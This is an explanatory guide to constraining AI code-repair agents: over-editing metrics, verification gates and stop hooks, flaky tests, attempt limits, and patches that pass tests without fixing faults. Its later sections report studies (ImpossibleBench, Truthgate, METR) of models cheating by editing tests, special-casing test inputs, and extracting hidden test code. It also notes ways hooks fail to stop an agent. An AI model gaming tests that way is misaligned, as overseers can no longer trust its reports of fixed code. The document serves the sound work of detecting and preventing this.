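Permissions determine which files a repair agent can change, but they don't stop it from adding new features to those files. The no-new-features rule forbids additions that users or other code could come to rely on, such as new behaviour, an option, a dependency or a public function (one that other files can call). It also forbids refactoring, renaming or reformatting that the repair doesn't require. Changing more code or behaviour than the repair requires is called over-editing.

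### One fault, two repairs

JavaScript numbers the months from 0, so January is 0 and December is 11. Suppose src/date.js returns that number unchanged:

```
export function monthNumber(date) {
  return date.getMonth();
}
```

A test expects 1 for a date in January and gets 0. The smallest repair is to make the middle line `return date.getMonth() + 1;`. But an agent might rewrite the function instead:

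```
export function isValidDate(value) {
  return value instanceof Date && !Number.isNaN(value.getTime());
}

export function monthNumber(date, { zeroBased = false } = {}) {
  if (!isValidDate(date)) {
    throw new TypeError("Expected a valid date");
  }
  const month = date.getMonth();
  return zeroBased ? month : month + 1;
}
```

Suppose it also adds a line to src/index.js that makes isValidDate available to the library's users. Both versions pass the test. Git counts an altered line as one removed and one added, which gives these totals:

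| | One-line repair | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 1 | 11 |
| Lines removed | 1 | 2 |
| Files touched | 1 | 2 |
| New public functions | 0 | 1 (isValidDate) |
| New options | 0 | 1 (zeroBased) |

A reviewer can check the one-line repair at a glance, but to check the rewrite they must also answer questions unrelated to the fault, such as who needs `zeroBased` and whether every caller passes a valid date.

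The rewrite may also introduce a new fault. For an invalid date, the original function returned NaN, JavaScript's "not a number" value, but the rewritten function throws an error. If a page shows a dash when it receives NaN, it will now crash, and the test doesn't cover this case.

If somebody reverts the patch to stop the crash, the wrong month comes back and any code that has started to use isValidDate or zeroBased breaks.

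*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes an off-by-one error that can be fixed by changing one line. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and added 60, including code to validate inputs, convert types and resample a curve. Its version and the one-line fix pass the same five tests.

### Measuring over-editing

The simplest measure divides the number of lines the agent changed by the number in a reference fix, usually the developer's own. The rewrite above scores 13/2, or 6.5. This ratio treats tests and documentation like any other code, so it can be very misleading. *Refine After Generation* (2026) evaluated 28 repair systems on SWE-bench, a collection of faults from real Python projects, and found that all of them changed more than the developers did, by a median of 122%. One system's patches were over 150 times the size of the reference. But the four systems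 with the largest patches also added the most auxiliary material, so their totals overstated the changes to the program itself.

Zhu, Lim and Kan use edit distance, the smallest number of tokens (words and symbols) that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into another. They divide it by the length of the longer version and subtract the distance that the repair required anyway:

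```
d(X, Y) = edit distance between X and Y / tokens in the longer one
excess  = d(agent's version, faulty version)
          - d(reference fix, faulty version)
```

The one-line repair inserts two tokens into the body of monthNumber, which then has nine tokens, so the repair's distance is 2/9, or 0.22. The rewrite's distance is 29/35, or 0.83, so its excess is 0.61. These figures exclude isValidDate and the new option in the function's first line, because neither is in the body.

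Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of repairs without knowing which model had written them. Where a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair also had the lower excess distance in 94.8% of cases. But a high excess distance doesn't prove over-editing. In a separate check of 100 high-scoring repairs, about 18% of the clear cases were different but valid fixes.

Added cognitive complexity counts the branches and nesting that a repair introduces beyond those in the reference. The rewrite of monthNumber adds two points, one for the validity check and one for choosing between two month numbers. This measure detects short changes that make code harder to follow, but it matched the developers' view of reviewability only 73% of the time.

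Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, use a measure that needs no reference fix. They split a patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undo one block at a time and rerun the tests. A block is needed if undoing it makes a test fail:

```
necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks
```

The result depends heavily on the tests. With the benchmark's tests alone, 33% of the code blocks in developers' own patches counted as unneeded. Further checks of the program's behavior reduced that to 3%. Large blocks can also hide over-editing. The rewrite of date.js forms a single block, and undoing it brings the fault back, so the validation and the new option count as needed.

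None of these measures shows whether a repair is correct. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) tested repairs to files that configure cloud infrastructure. The prompting method with the smallest patches passed verification in 32–42% of cases, compared with 68–92% for a method that fed verification results back to the model. A correct patch can also be large, for example when the same mistake occurs in 20 files.

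### How much current models over-edit

Zhu, Lim and Kan put one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions, so that no repair needed to touch more than two lines. They then classified the 530 passing repairs with the highest excess from five leading models. A repair could fall into several categories:

| Type of over-editing | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Broad validation, checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
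| Solving the task again instead of repairing the code | 63.2% |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| Extra features, such as plots or reports | 23.6% |
| Backup resources or built-in data | 3.2% |

A minority of the over-edits added extra features. The most common kind added input validation, which a model could easily regard as part of a careful repair, so a rule that forbids only new features may not prevent it.

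Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a model's edits that the repair needed in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. They told all nine models to make minimal edits, but none exceeded 72%. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of the programs, yet only 40% of its edits were necessary. About 50% of Claude Code's edits were necessary, even though it had access to the tests and their error messages.

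The evidence from whole repositories is more favourable. Goel and colleagues examined 7,660 successful patches from 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. By the benchmark's tests, 88.7% of the agents' code blocks were needed, compared with 86.4% of the developers'. Under stricter behavioural checks, the agents' share was 4.5 percentage points lower than the developers', so it is unclear whether agents add more unnecessary code than developers do.

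The unneeded code still matters, because 89% of the blocks changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to the tested ones. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. An operator can therefore reduce over-editing by choosing a different model.

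The two kinds of study probably get different results partly because their tasks differ in size. A model can easily rewrite a ten-line function, but few agents would rewrite a large repository to fix one fault. The single-function results are best read as a warning about how much an agent may rewrite within the function it chooses to edit.

### Pull requests that maintainers reject

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed agents' patches for three SWE-bench projects. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Their reasons included verbosity and departures from project conventions, as Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues note in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026).

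Studies of real pull requests also link rejection to size, but they don't isolate scope as the cause. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had rejected 46.41% of the agents' fixes in its dataset. The median rejected fix changed between 81 and 293 lines, depending on the reason for rejection. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) sampled both human and agent pull requests, and agents had written every one that maintainers rejected for its size. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 92 rejected pull requests by hand and listed complexity among the most common reasons for rejection.

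Many rejections of agents' pull requests have nothing to do with scope. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) classified 353 rejections. About 36% showed a technical failure, such as a failing test, 31% had a workflow reason, such as a duplicate, and 33% had no identifiable reason. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a finding that projects merge larger changes less often, but larger changes probably also attempt harder tasks.

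### Asking for a smaller change

Zhu, Lim and Kan tested the effect of adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. Average excess distance across 50 model settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in every setting. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. Excess distance fell from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort but changed little for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits.

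They also compared several instructions on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction | Passed the tests | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the function | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the fault first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line limit appears to do best on edit size, but every fault in this experiment could be fixed in one or two lines, and some faults in real repositories need more than three.

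An instruction to keep changes minimal can also make repairs less reliable. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction on older models in *QiMeng-PRepair*. GPT-4's success rate rose from 85% to 87% on Python but fell from 70% to 56% on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

For whole repositories, the evidence is mixed. In *Refine After Generation*, systems that asked for a minimal patch produced patches 209% larger than the developer's, compared with 191% for systems with no such instruction. The comparison appears to be between different systems, so other differences between them could have hidden a benefit from the instruction. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing the statement of authorised scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0% to 17.1%.

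The instruction costs almost nothing, so it belongs in every repair job. OpenAI's archived recipe asks for the minimal change and forbids unrelated refactoring, but a more specific version would also name the additions that models tend to make:

```
Change only what the fault requires.
Do not add options, public functions or dependencies.
Do not add input checks or fallbacks unless their absence
is the fault.
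Do not rename, reformat or reorganise other code.
Add one test that fails without the repair.
Report other problems in your closing message. Do not fix them.
```

### Enforcing the rule outside the prompt

A limit on patch size is easy to automate, since Git can count the changed lines. It catches sprawling patches but is a poor way to detect new features. The rewrite of monthNumber changes 13 lines, while the developers' patches that METR sampled average about 17, so a limit low enough to block the rewrite would also block many correct repairs. GitHub's max-patch-files setting counts only files, and the rewrite touches two. A size limit works better for triggering human review than for rejecting patches automatically. It should count tests separately, or it will discourage the agent from writing them.

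A script can also detect some additions by comparing the dependency manifest and the list of public names before and after the repair. In the example, it would report isValidDate but miss zeroBased, which is an option of an existing function. If the project records the type of each function's inputs, comparing those records would reveal the option too. None of these comparisons would reveal that monthNumber now throws an error for an invalid date.

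Goel and colleagues tested two ways to remove unneeded code after the agent has finished. In one, the model had to justify each change in its own patch and drop any it couldn't justify. The other automatically undid each block whose removal left the agent's own tests and the repository's existing tests passing:

| | Model reviews its own patch | Automatic removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code blocks found | 35.5% | 67.3% |
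| Removed blocks that really were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Patches that no longer solved the task | 1.8% | 10.9% |

Automatic removal broke about one patch in nine, and it was possible for only 2,495 of the 6,724 patches. When it broke a patch, it had usually removed necessary behaviour that none of the available tests covered. An unattended job should therefore use this method to mark suspicious code for a reviewer rather than delete it.

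Only a reviewer who understands the fault can decide whether a change is part of the repair, and that reviewer could be a second model. When Zhu, Lim and Kan gave 500 repairs to five different models, the models agreed closely on which repairs added features, but less closely on which changed the function's outputs or side effects. However, each model could see the known minimal fix, which a reviewer of a real repair would not have. A second model is a reasonable filter before human review, especially if it has to name the part of the fault report that each change addresses.

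### When a strict rule produces a worse repair

The smallest patch sometimes leaves the underlying bug in place. Suppose three files already add 1 to the result of monthNumber, and the receipts page shows the wrong month because it doesn't. Adding 1 on that page takes one line, while fixing monthNumber means changing the function and removing the correction from the three other files. An agent told to make the smallest patch would change the receipts page, and the next developer to call monthNumber could make the same mistake.

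Agents already tend to work around faulty code instead of removing it. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a model to classify patches that five models had submitted to SWE-bench Verified. In 29% of the 1,703 passing patches, the agent kept code that the developer had removed and added a condition or bypass around it. Some of these workarounds may be valid alternatives, but 61% of the workarounds were larger than the developer's patch. A rule against unrelated changes should therefore state that agents may delete code that the repair makes obsolete.

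Looking for a failure's cause doesn't have to make patches larger. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) gave agents an automatic diagnosis of how each failure arose. Among the faults that agents solved both with and without the diagnosis, median patch sizes differed by at most two lines. This evidence is limited because about half of the sampled diagnoses contained no cause near the fault.

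A strict limit on new code would rule out regression tests, which check that a repaired fault has not returned. The repair itself doesn't need these tests, but they are still worth having. Goel and colleagues planted small faults in repaired programs and found that the tests added by agents caught 68% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%.

Reasonable exceptions to the rule are:

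- A regression test for the fault, with any test data it needs.
- Changes to other files that would break without them, such as the three callers of monthNumber.
- Removal of code that the repair makes obsolete.
- A new check, when the missing check is the fault.
- A dependency upgrade, when the fault is in the dependency and a person approves the change.

The agent should justify each exception in the pull request. If it identifies an improvement that no exception covers, it can describe it there and leave the code unchanged. A developer who wants isValidDate can then request it as a separate change, with its own tests and entry in the project's history.

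## Requiring a verification command to succeed

A patch can stay within every limit on scope, secrets and new features and still not repair the fault. The operator therefore names a verification command, usually a test run, whose exit code determines whether the repair counts as done. A verification gate stops the agent from finishing, or the job from publishing the patch, until that command succeeds.

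### The gate as an algorithm

```
repair(commit, command, limit):
    if run(command, clean copy of commit) succeeds:
        stop: "fault not reproduced"

    repeat up to limit times:
        the agent edits its working copy
        result = run(command, working copy)
        if result succeeds: leave the loop
        give the output to the agent
    if the command never succeeded:
        stop: "not repaired"

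    patch = changes from commit to the working copy
    fresh = new clean copy of commit
    apply patch to fresh
    if run(command, fresh) fails:
        stop: "works only in the agent's copy"
    publish patch
```

Running the verification command before the repair confirms that there is something to fix. A CI run can fail because a download server was briefly unavailable. An agent that starts work on such a failure may change a correct function, and the command will then succeed regardless of the change. The job should also check that the expected test failed, since a missing library also produces a non-zero exit code. OpenAI's archived recipe starts only after a failed CI run, but it doesn't reproduce the failure before starting Codex.

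Inside the loop, an agent that has wrongly treated a repair as finished can use the command's output to correct its mistake. In the date example, the output would show that the test expected 1 and got 0. The limit on attempts stops a job from running all night on a fault the agent can't fix and reduces the number of wrong patches that pass by luck.

The final run catches patches that work only in the agent's copy. During a long session the agent may have installed a library by hand, created a file that Git ignores, or left a test server running. Tests that depend on these leftovers pass for the agent but fail for everyone else. The clean copy should receive the patch exactly as the job will publish it. If the publishing rules remove package-lock.json, for example, the final run must not use the agent's version of that file. If other people have merged changes in the meantime, the final run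 should start from the newest version of the branch.

Bug reports often arrive without a test that shows the fault, as *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) points out, so the agent has to write one during the repair. Once the test is written, the job applies only that test to the original code, where it must fail. The job then applies the whole patch, and the test must pass. A test that passes both times doesn't reproduce the fault.

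### Who runs the command

If only the agent runs the verification command, the gate depends on the agent's final message. The agent may have run the tests before its last edit, run one test file instead of all of them, or misread a long output.

A stop hook moves the decision into the harness. It runs when the model tries to end its turn, and its reply can send the agent back to work. The documentation from Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI's *Hooks*, along with Google's *Hooks reference* and Cursor's *Hooks*, describes these versions:

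| Product | Event | Reply that sends the agent back | Built-in limit on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Stop | "block" or exit code 2 | Eight in a row, but each tool call resets the count |
| Codex | Stop | "block" or exit code 2 | None documented |
| Copilot CLI | agentStop | "block" | None documented |
| Gemini CLI | AfterAgent | "deny" (or "block") or exit code 2 | None documented |
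| Cursor | stop | A follow-up message | Five by default |

Using "npm test" as a stop hook does not prevent an agent from finishing with failing tests in Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Copilot CLI. Test runners commonly exit with code 1 when a test fails. Claude Code treats that code as an error in the hook and lets the agent finish, while Gemini CLI only shows a warning. Copilot CLI logs and skips a hook that returns any non-zero code, so even exit code 2 has no effect on its agentStop event.

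Claude Code also treats a Stop hook itself as broken, and lets the agent stop, if the hook exits with 2, prints nothing to standard output, and reports a missing file in its error text. A test that fails because the patch deleted a data file could produce that text.

A small script avoids both problems by printing an explicit decision:

```
if timeout 600 /gate/verify > /tmp/verify.log 2>&1
then
    exit 0
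fi
echo '{"decision": "block",
       "reason": "Tests failed. See /tmp/verify.log."}'
exit 0
```

Here /gate/verify stands for the operator's verification script, which should be in a folder the agent can't change. All the products in the table except Cursor accept this form of reply.

The script stops the tests after 600 seconds and reports a failure. The hook's own time limit has to be longer, because when it runs out, Claude Code discards the hook's output and lets the agent finish. Copilot CLI also skips a hook that takes too long. The default limit is 30 seconds in Copilot CLI, 60 in Gemini CLI and 600 in Codex. With these defaults, a project whose tests take two minutes could use the same script to enforce them in Codex but not in Copilot CLI. The units also differ, so a timeout of 900 means 15 minutes in Codex but less than a second in Gemini CLI, which counts in milliseconds.

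Even a correct hook may not run. Claude Code has a setting that blocks an action when its hook fails, but it has no effect on Stop hooks, because Anthropic reasons that Claude can't repair a hook that won't start. If an API error ends the turn, Claude Code runs a different hook instead and ignores its exit code. Codex skips any new or changed hook until someone reviews it. This is a good defence against an agent that edits its own hook, but a fresh CI machine may have no record of the review. OpenAI lets administrators install managed hooks, which Codex trusts without review.

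A separate CI job doesn't depend on the agent's harness. If publication requires that job to succeed, a crash, a timeout or a missing script leaves the patch unpublished. However, the result arrives after the agent has stopped, so the agent can't use the output unless the operator starts another session. Using both the hook and the CI job makes sense, because the hook gives the agent a chance to correct its work and the CI job controls whether the patch is published.

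### What the command should contain

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) examines 33 benchmark and validation studies and argues that different checks answer different questions about a patch, which labels such as "correct" and "resolved" often conceal. A verification command for the date fault needs at least four kinds of check:

| Check | What success shows | A bad patch it would catch |
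|---|---|---|
| A test that reproduces the fault | The reported fault no longer occurs | One that changes an unrelated function |
| The existing tests | Behaviour they cover still works | One that fixes monthNumber but leaves three callers adding 1 again |
| The build | The project still compiles or packages | One with a missing bracket in a file that no test loads |
| Static checks, which inspect code without running it | The code has no errors of the kinds they look for | One that misspells a function's name in a rarely used branch |

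In a JavaScript project, the command could be:

```
npm run build && npm run lint && npm test
```

"Lint" is a common name for static checks. The "&&" runs each part only if the previous one succeeded, so a failure anywhere gives a non-zero exit code. If the operator puts the parts on separate lines of an ordinary shell script, it returns only the last part's exit code by default, and a broken build can go unnoticed. Piping the test output to another program to save it can also hide a failure, because the shell normally reports that program's exit code.

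The job should also confirm by name that the reproduction test ran, since some test runners succeed when they find no tests at all.

Some tests may already be failing for reasons unrelated to the date fault. If the command requires every test to pass, the agent can finish only by repairing those too, which conflicts with the rule against unrelated changes. The run before the repair provides a baseline of which tests passed and which failed. The gate can then require that the reproduction test now passes and that every test that passed before still does.

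If the full test suite takes too long to run after every attempt, the stop hook can run only the build, the reproduction test and the tests nearest the fault, and the clean rerun can run the full suite.

None of these checks shows that the tests are thorough or that the agent left them unchanged.

### CodeMender's validation steps

CodeMender is Google DeepMind's agent for finding and fixing security flaws. According to Google Cloud's *Scan and verify code vulnerabilities*, before repairing a flaw it writes and runs a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that reproduces the flaw. If the exploit doesn't work, the reported flaw may be a false alarm. Users can skip this run and rely on static analysis, but then they have no failing case to compare the repair with.

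Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs* lists the steps of the repair itself:

1. CodeMender generates a candidate patch.
2. It applies the patch to a copy of the source code.
3. It runs the operator's build command, which compiles the project and runs the tests.
4. It runs the exploit again and confirms that it no longer works.

CodeMender applies the patch to the user's own files only after this, and by default it first asks for confirmation of each one. Because it works on a copy, a failed attempt never leaves half-finished edits in the project. However, this may be less strict than using a clean checkout, because a copy of a developer's folder can include files left over from earlier builds.

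The default build command in Google Cloud's *Install and configure the CLI* is `make build && make test`. This command and the exploit together cover most of the checks in the table, and an operator can append static checks to the command.

An example from Meta (2025), which published a benchmark for AI-generated security fixes, shows why CodeMender needs both the tests and the exploit. A function copies text into a space that holds eight characters, and longer text crashes the program. The simple repair copies only as much as fits. Meta confirms the repair by feeding in the input that caused the crash, and notes that further checks are possible. The repair stops the crash, but the function now silently cuts long text short. If another part of the program needs the whole text, only the project's tests could reveal the damage. But those tests might all have passed before the repair, since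 the flaw had gone unnoticed, so without the exploit, passing them again would not show that the flaw was gone.

Google also uses CodeMender in OSS-Fuzz, its service that looks for crashes in open-source projects by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that the service tests each fix in an isolated environment, where it must compile, stop the crash and pass the functionality tests. During the beta, Google engineers also review each proposed patch before maintainers see it. Kilian and Ingram don't report how many patches the engineers reject after the automatic checks have passed, which would be the most useful number for judging those checks.

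### Tests that sometimes fail for no reason

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code hasn't changed. It may depend on timing, test order or a slow network.

A low rate of such failures matters in a large suite. Suppose a project has 200 tests, and each fails spuriously 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. A correct patch passes the command only if every test passes:

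```
one test passes:       1 - 0.001  = 0.999
all 200 tests pass:    0.999^200  ≈ 0.82
```

The gate therefore rejects a correct patch in about 18% of runs. The algorithm requires two successful runs, one in the agent's copy and one in the clean copy, and a correct patch passes both on the first try only 67% of the time (0.999^400). For a correct patch to pass a single run 99% of the time, each test could fail spuriously only about once in 20,000 runs.

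Spurious failures may do more harm inside the loop than at the end. An agent that has just made the right repair may respond to an unrelated error message by undoing the repair or changing working code.

Repairing the flaky tests would be the best remedy, but it is slow. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs them with a language model. On industrial code, the system repaired 47.6% of the reproducible flaky tests and developers accepted 51.8% of those fixes, so roughly a quarter of the reproducible tests received an accepted fix.

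Rerunning only the tests that failed takes less compute. The gate then rejects a correct patch only if the same test fails spuriously twice, which has a probability of 0.001², or one in a million. Across 200 tests, that would happen about once in 5,000 runs. In practice the benefit is smaller, because failures often share a cause. If an overloaded machine makes ten tests time out, an immediate rerun on that machine may time out again.

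Reruns also make it easier for a bad patch to pass the gate. If a patch introduces a timing fault that makes one test fail half the time, it has a 50% chance of passing a single run, but a 75% chance if one rerun is allowed. The operator should allow reruns only for tests that failed intermittently on the original code, and should record every rerun. A test that became flaky after the patch is a reason to reject the patch.

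The reported fault may be intermittent. If the reproduction test fails in one run out of five, it passes 80% of the time without any repair, so one success is almost worthless as evidence. If the fault were still there, fourteen successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time (0.8^14). The test also needs repeated runs before the repair, since a single pass doesn't prove that the fault is absent.

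### How many attempts to allow

Each new attempt is also another chance for a wrong patch to pass. If a wrong attempt passes with a probability of 5%, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is:

```
one wrong attempt fails:     1 - 0.05   = 0.95
all ten fail:                0.95^10    ≈ 0.60
at least one passes:         1 - 0.60   = 0.40
```

With three attempts the figure is 14%, and with 20 it is 64%.

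These are the odds for a fault the agent can't repair. To choose a limit, the operator also has to consider the correct repairs that later attempts would produce. Suppose that in 100 jobs, the agent can repair half of the faults, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and can never repair the other half. Every correct patch passes, and so do 5% of wrong ones. Each job ends at the first pass:

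| Attempts allowed | Correct repairs | Wrong patches that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4 |
| 3 | 43 | 9 |
| 5 | 46 | 14 |
| 10 | 48 | 22 |

Going from one attempt to three adds 18 correct repairs and about five wrong patches, while going from three to ten adds five correct repairs and 13 wrong patches. Early attempts fix most of the faults the agent can fix, so later attempts go mainly to faults it can't. In this example, about 98% of the patches that first pass on the tenth attempt are wrong.

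The inputs are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, because the agent sees the output of the previous one. That output can help it find the real cause, but it can also help it pass the tests without repairing the fault. The pattern should still hold wherever there are some faults the agent can't repair, and it favours a limit of perhaps three to five attempts. The pull request should state how many attempts the agent needed, so that a reviewer can check a fix more carefully if it passed only on a later attempt.

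The clean rerun removes only some of these wrong patches. It will probably catch a patch that passed because of a random event during the test run, since the probability of two such events in a row is 0.25%. But a patch that passed because the tests don't cover what it breaks will pass every rerun.

Claude Code's built-in cap of eight doesn't limit repair attempts, because the count restarts whenever Claude calls a tool, and any real attempt requires a tool call to edit a file. The cap stops an agent that keeps replying without calling any tools. Cursor passes its hook the number of follow-ups so far, but for the other products the operator's script should keep its own count in a file the agent can't edit. When the count reaches the limit, the script lets the agent stop, and the CI job still blocks a failing patch from being published.

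### Running changed code

The verification command runs the repository's code, including the agent's new edits. If the gate runs it with more access than the agent had, code the agent added in src/ can take actions during verification that the sandbox blocked during the repair.

Stop hooks in Claude Code run outside the command sandbox and can inherit credentials from Claude Code's environment, so the hook's script should start the tests inside its own sandbox, or the operator should put the whole agent in a container. CodeMender's sandbox is off by default, so the build command and the exploit run directly on the user's machine unless someone enables it.

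With the sandbox on, CodeMender blocks all network access, so a build that downloads libraries fails. Google Cloud suggests installing the libraries beforehand or opening the network completely, since CodeMender can't yet allow individual addresses. Installing them first is safer for code nobody has reviewed.

The command also needs a time limit, because a patch can introduce an infinite loop. The job should count a timeout as a failure. It should also end every process the tests started, because a leftover server could affect the next attempt.

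The clean rerun needs its own job, because adding the tests to the publishing job in OpenAI's current recipe would let unreviewed code write to the repository. A third job, with read-only access and no keys, can run between the one that makes the patch and the one that publishes it. This job applies the patch to a clean copy and runs the verification command. The publishing job starts only if the command succeeds.

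## Repairs that pass the command and are still wrong

A successful verification command shows only that the patch passed that command's checks. An overfitted patch satisfies the available tests without correctly repairing the fault. This can happen because the tests are too weak to detect a wrong patch or the command checks something other than the reported fault. It can also happen because the agent changes the tests or uses special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the tests' inputs.

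### One function and two tests

Every fourth year is a leap year, except that a century year is one only if it is divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 wasn't. Suppose src/date.js contains this function:

```
export function daysInFebruary(year) {
  return year % 4 === 0 ? 29 : 28;
}
```

A user reports the wrong answer for 1900. The project has two tests, and only the one for 1900 fails:

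```
expect(daysInFebruary(1900)).toBe(28);
expect(daysInFebruary(2024)).toBe(29);
```

An agent that applies only half of the century rule might change the middle line to this:

```
  return year % 4 === 0 && year % 100 !== 0 ? 29 : 28;
```

Both tests now pass, but the function returns 28 days for February 2000, which the faulty version got right. Far more programs handle dates in 2000 than in 1900, so this repair probably makes the program worse.

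Other patches also pass without repairing the fault:

| Version | 1900 (tested) | 2024 (tested) | 2000 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 28 | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Faulty original | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Half of the century rule | 28 | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| Special case that returns 28 for 1900 | 28 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Original code, with the 1900 test changed to expect 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |

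The half-rule patch may be an honest mistake, while the last two patches exploit the tests. Tests for other years would expose the special case, but an agent could edit those tests too.

Suppose the user saw the wrong date on the calendar page, which has its own copy of the leap-year rule in src/calendar.js. The agent repairs src/date.js correctly and the command succeeds, but the page still shows 29 February 1900. The tests are adequate for the function they cover, but they don't cover the faulty one in src/calendar.js.

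### What researchers found in 2015

Overfitted patches were a problem before anyone used language models for repair. Earlier systems made mechanical changes to a program, such as deleting a statement or copying one from elsewhere, until its tests passed. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published patches of three such systems:

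| System | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a patch that really passed the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Much of the drop between the first two columns came from checks that tested the wrong thing. Some accepted any patched program that ended with exit code 0, even if its output was wrong. Weak tests explain most of the remaining drop. Of GenProg's 110 patches that really passed, 104 were equivalent to deleting some of the program's functionality, which passes when no test covers the deleted part.

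*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested automated repair tools on 998 faulty versions of small programs written by students in a programming course. Each program had two independent test suites, so one could guide the repair while the other measured the result. The median patch from GenProg and from RSRepair (which the study calls TrpAutoRepair) passed all the tests used for the repair but only 75% of the others. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break something in the program than to fix it. The students' own fixes also overfitted to the tests, and the tools did no worse.

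These counts are weak evidence of how often today's models get a repair wrong, because a model can read a fault report and the older systems couldn't. Researchers still use the method. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), two researchers inspected every patch that passed the tests and counted it as correct only if it was equivalent to the developer's fix.

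### Tests that no honest solution can pass

It is hard to tell from a passing patch whether the agent exploited the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by changing the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the task description. In the one-off version, a single test requires a wrong answer. In the conflicting version, two tests require different answers for the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it finds a flawed test. Zhong and colleagues call any pass cheating because it breaks these instructions.

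ImpossibleBench includes 349 one-off and 349 conflicting repair tasks made from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off versions of 103 short programming problems, it passed only 2.9%. Among other methods, models cheated by editing a test, special-casing its input, making an object compare as equal to anything, and counting calls so that the same input gave different answers. On the conflicting repair tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mix of methods.

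These rates don't measure how often ordinary repairs are wrong. An ordinary job usually has a legitimate solution, so the agent has less reason to look for another way to pass. The score also counts some edits that a maintainer might want. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a false assertion in a test and reversed it, with a comment explaining why. The new assertion was probably right, but the agent had changed a test without permission instead of reporting the error.

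A newer study tested models from 2026 on the short problems. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the tests outside the agent's reach and got these results:

| Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

Every pass came from special-casing. No passing solution contained an edited test, and no model passed a conflicting task. The low rates for Opus and Haiku are encouraging, but they may not carry over to repository repairs, because GPT-5 cheated much more on those than on short problems.

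A limit on repair attempts would probably have prevented few of these passes. Across Ghosh's baseline runs and runs with a warning about monitoring, 16 of 55 cheating solutions contained the special case before the agent had run any test. A long series of failures didn't make cheating noticeably more likely. Zhong and colleagues, though, found that multiple submissions slightly raised the average cheating rate on conflicting repair tasks, from 33% to 38%.

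### METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make it impossible to say how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of software tasks:

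| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, although it notes that prompt and task wording can affect the rate.

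An operator who counts every passing patch as a successful repair has the same problem, because an agent that exploits the tests more often can appear better at repairing code.

### Passing patches that maintainers reject

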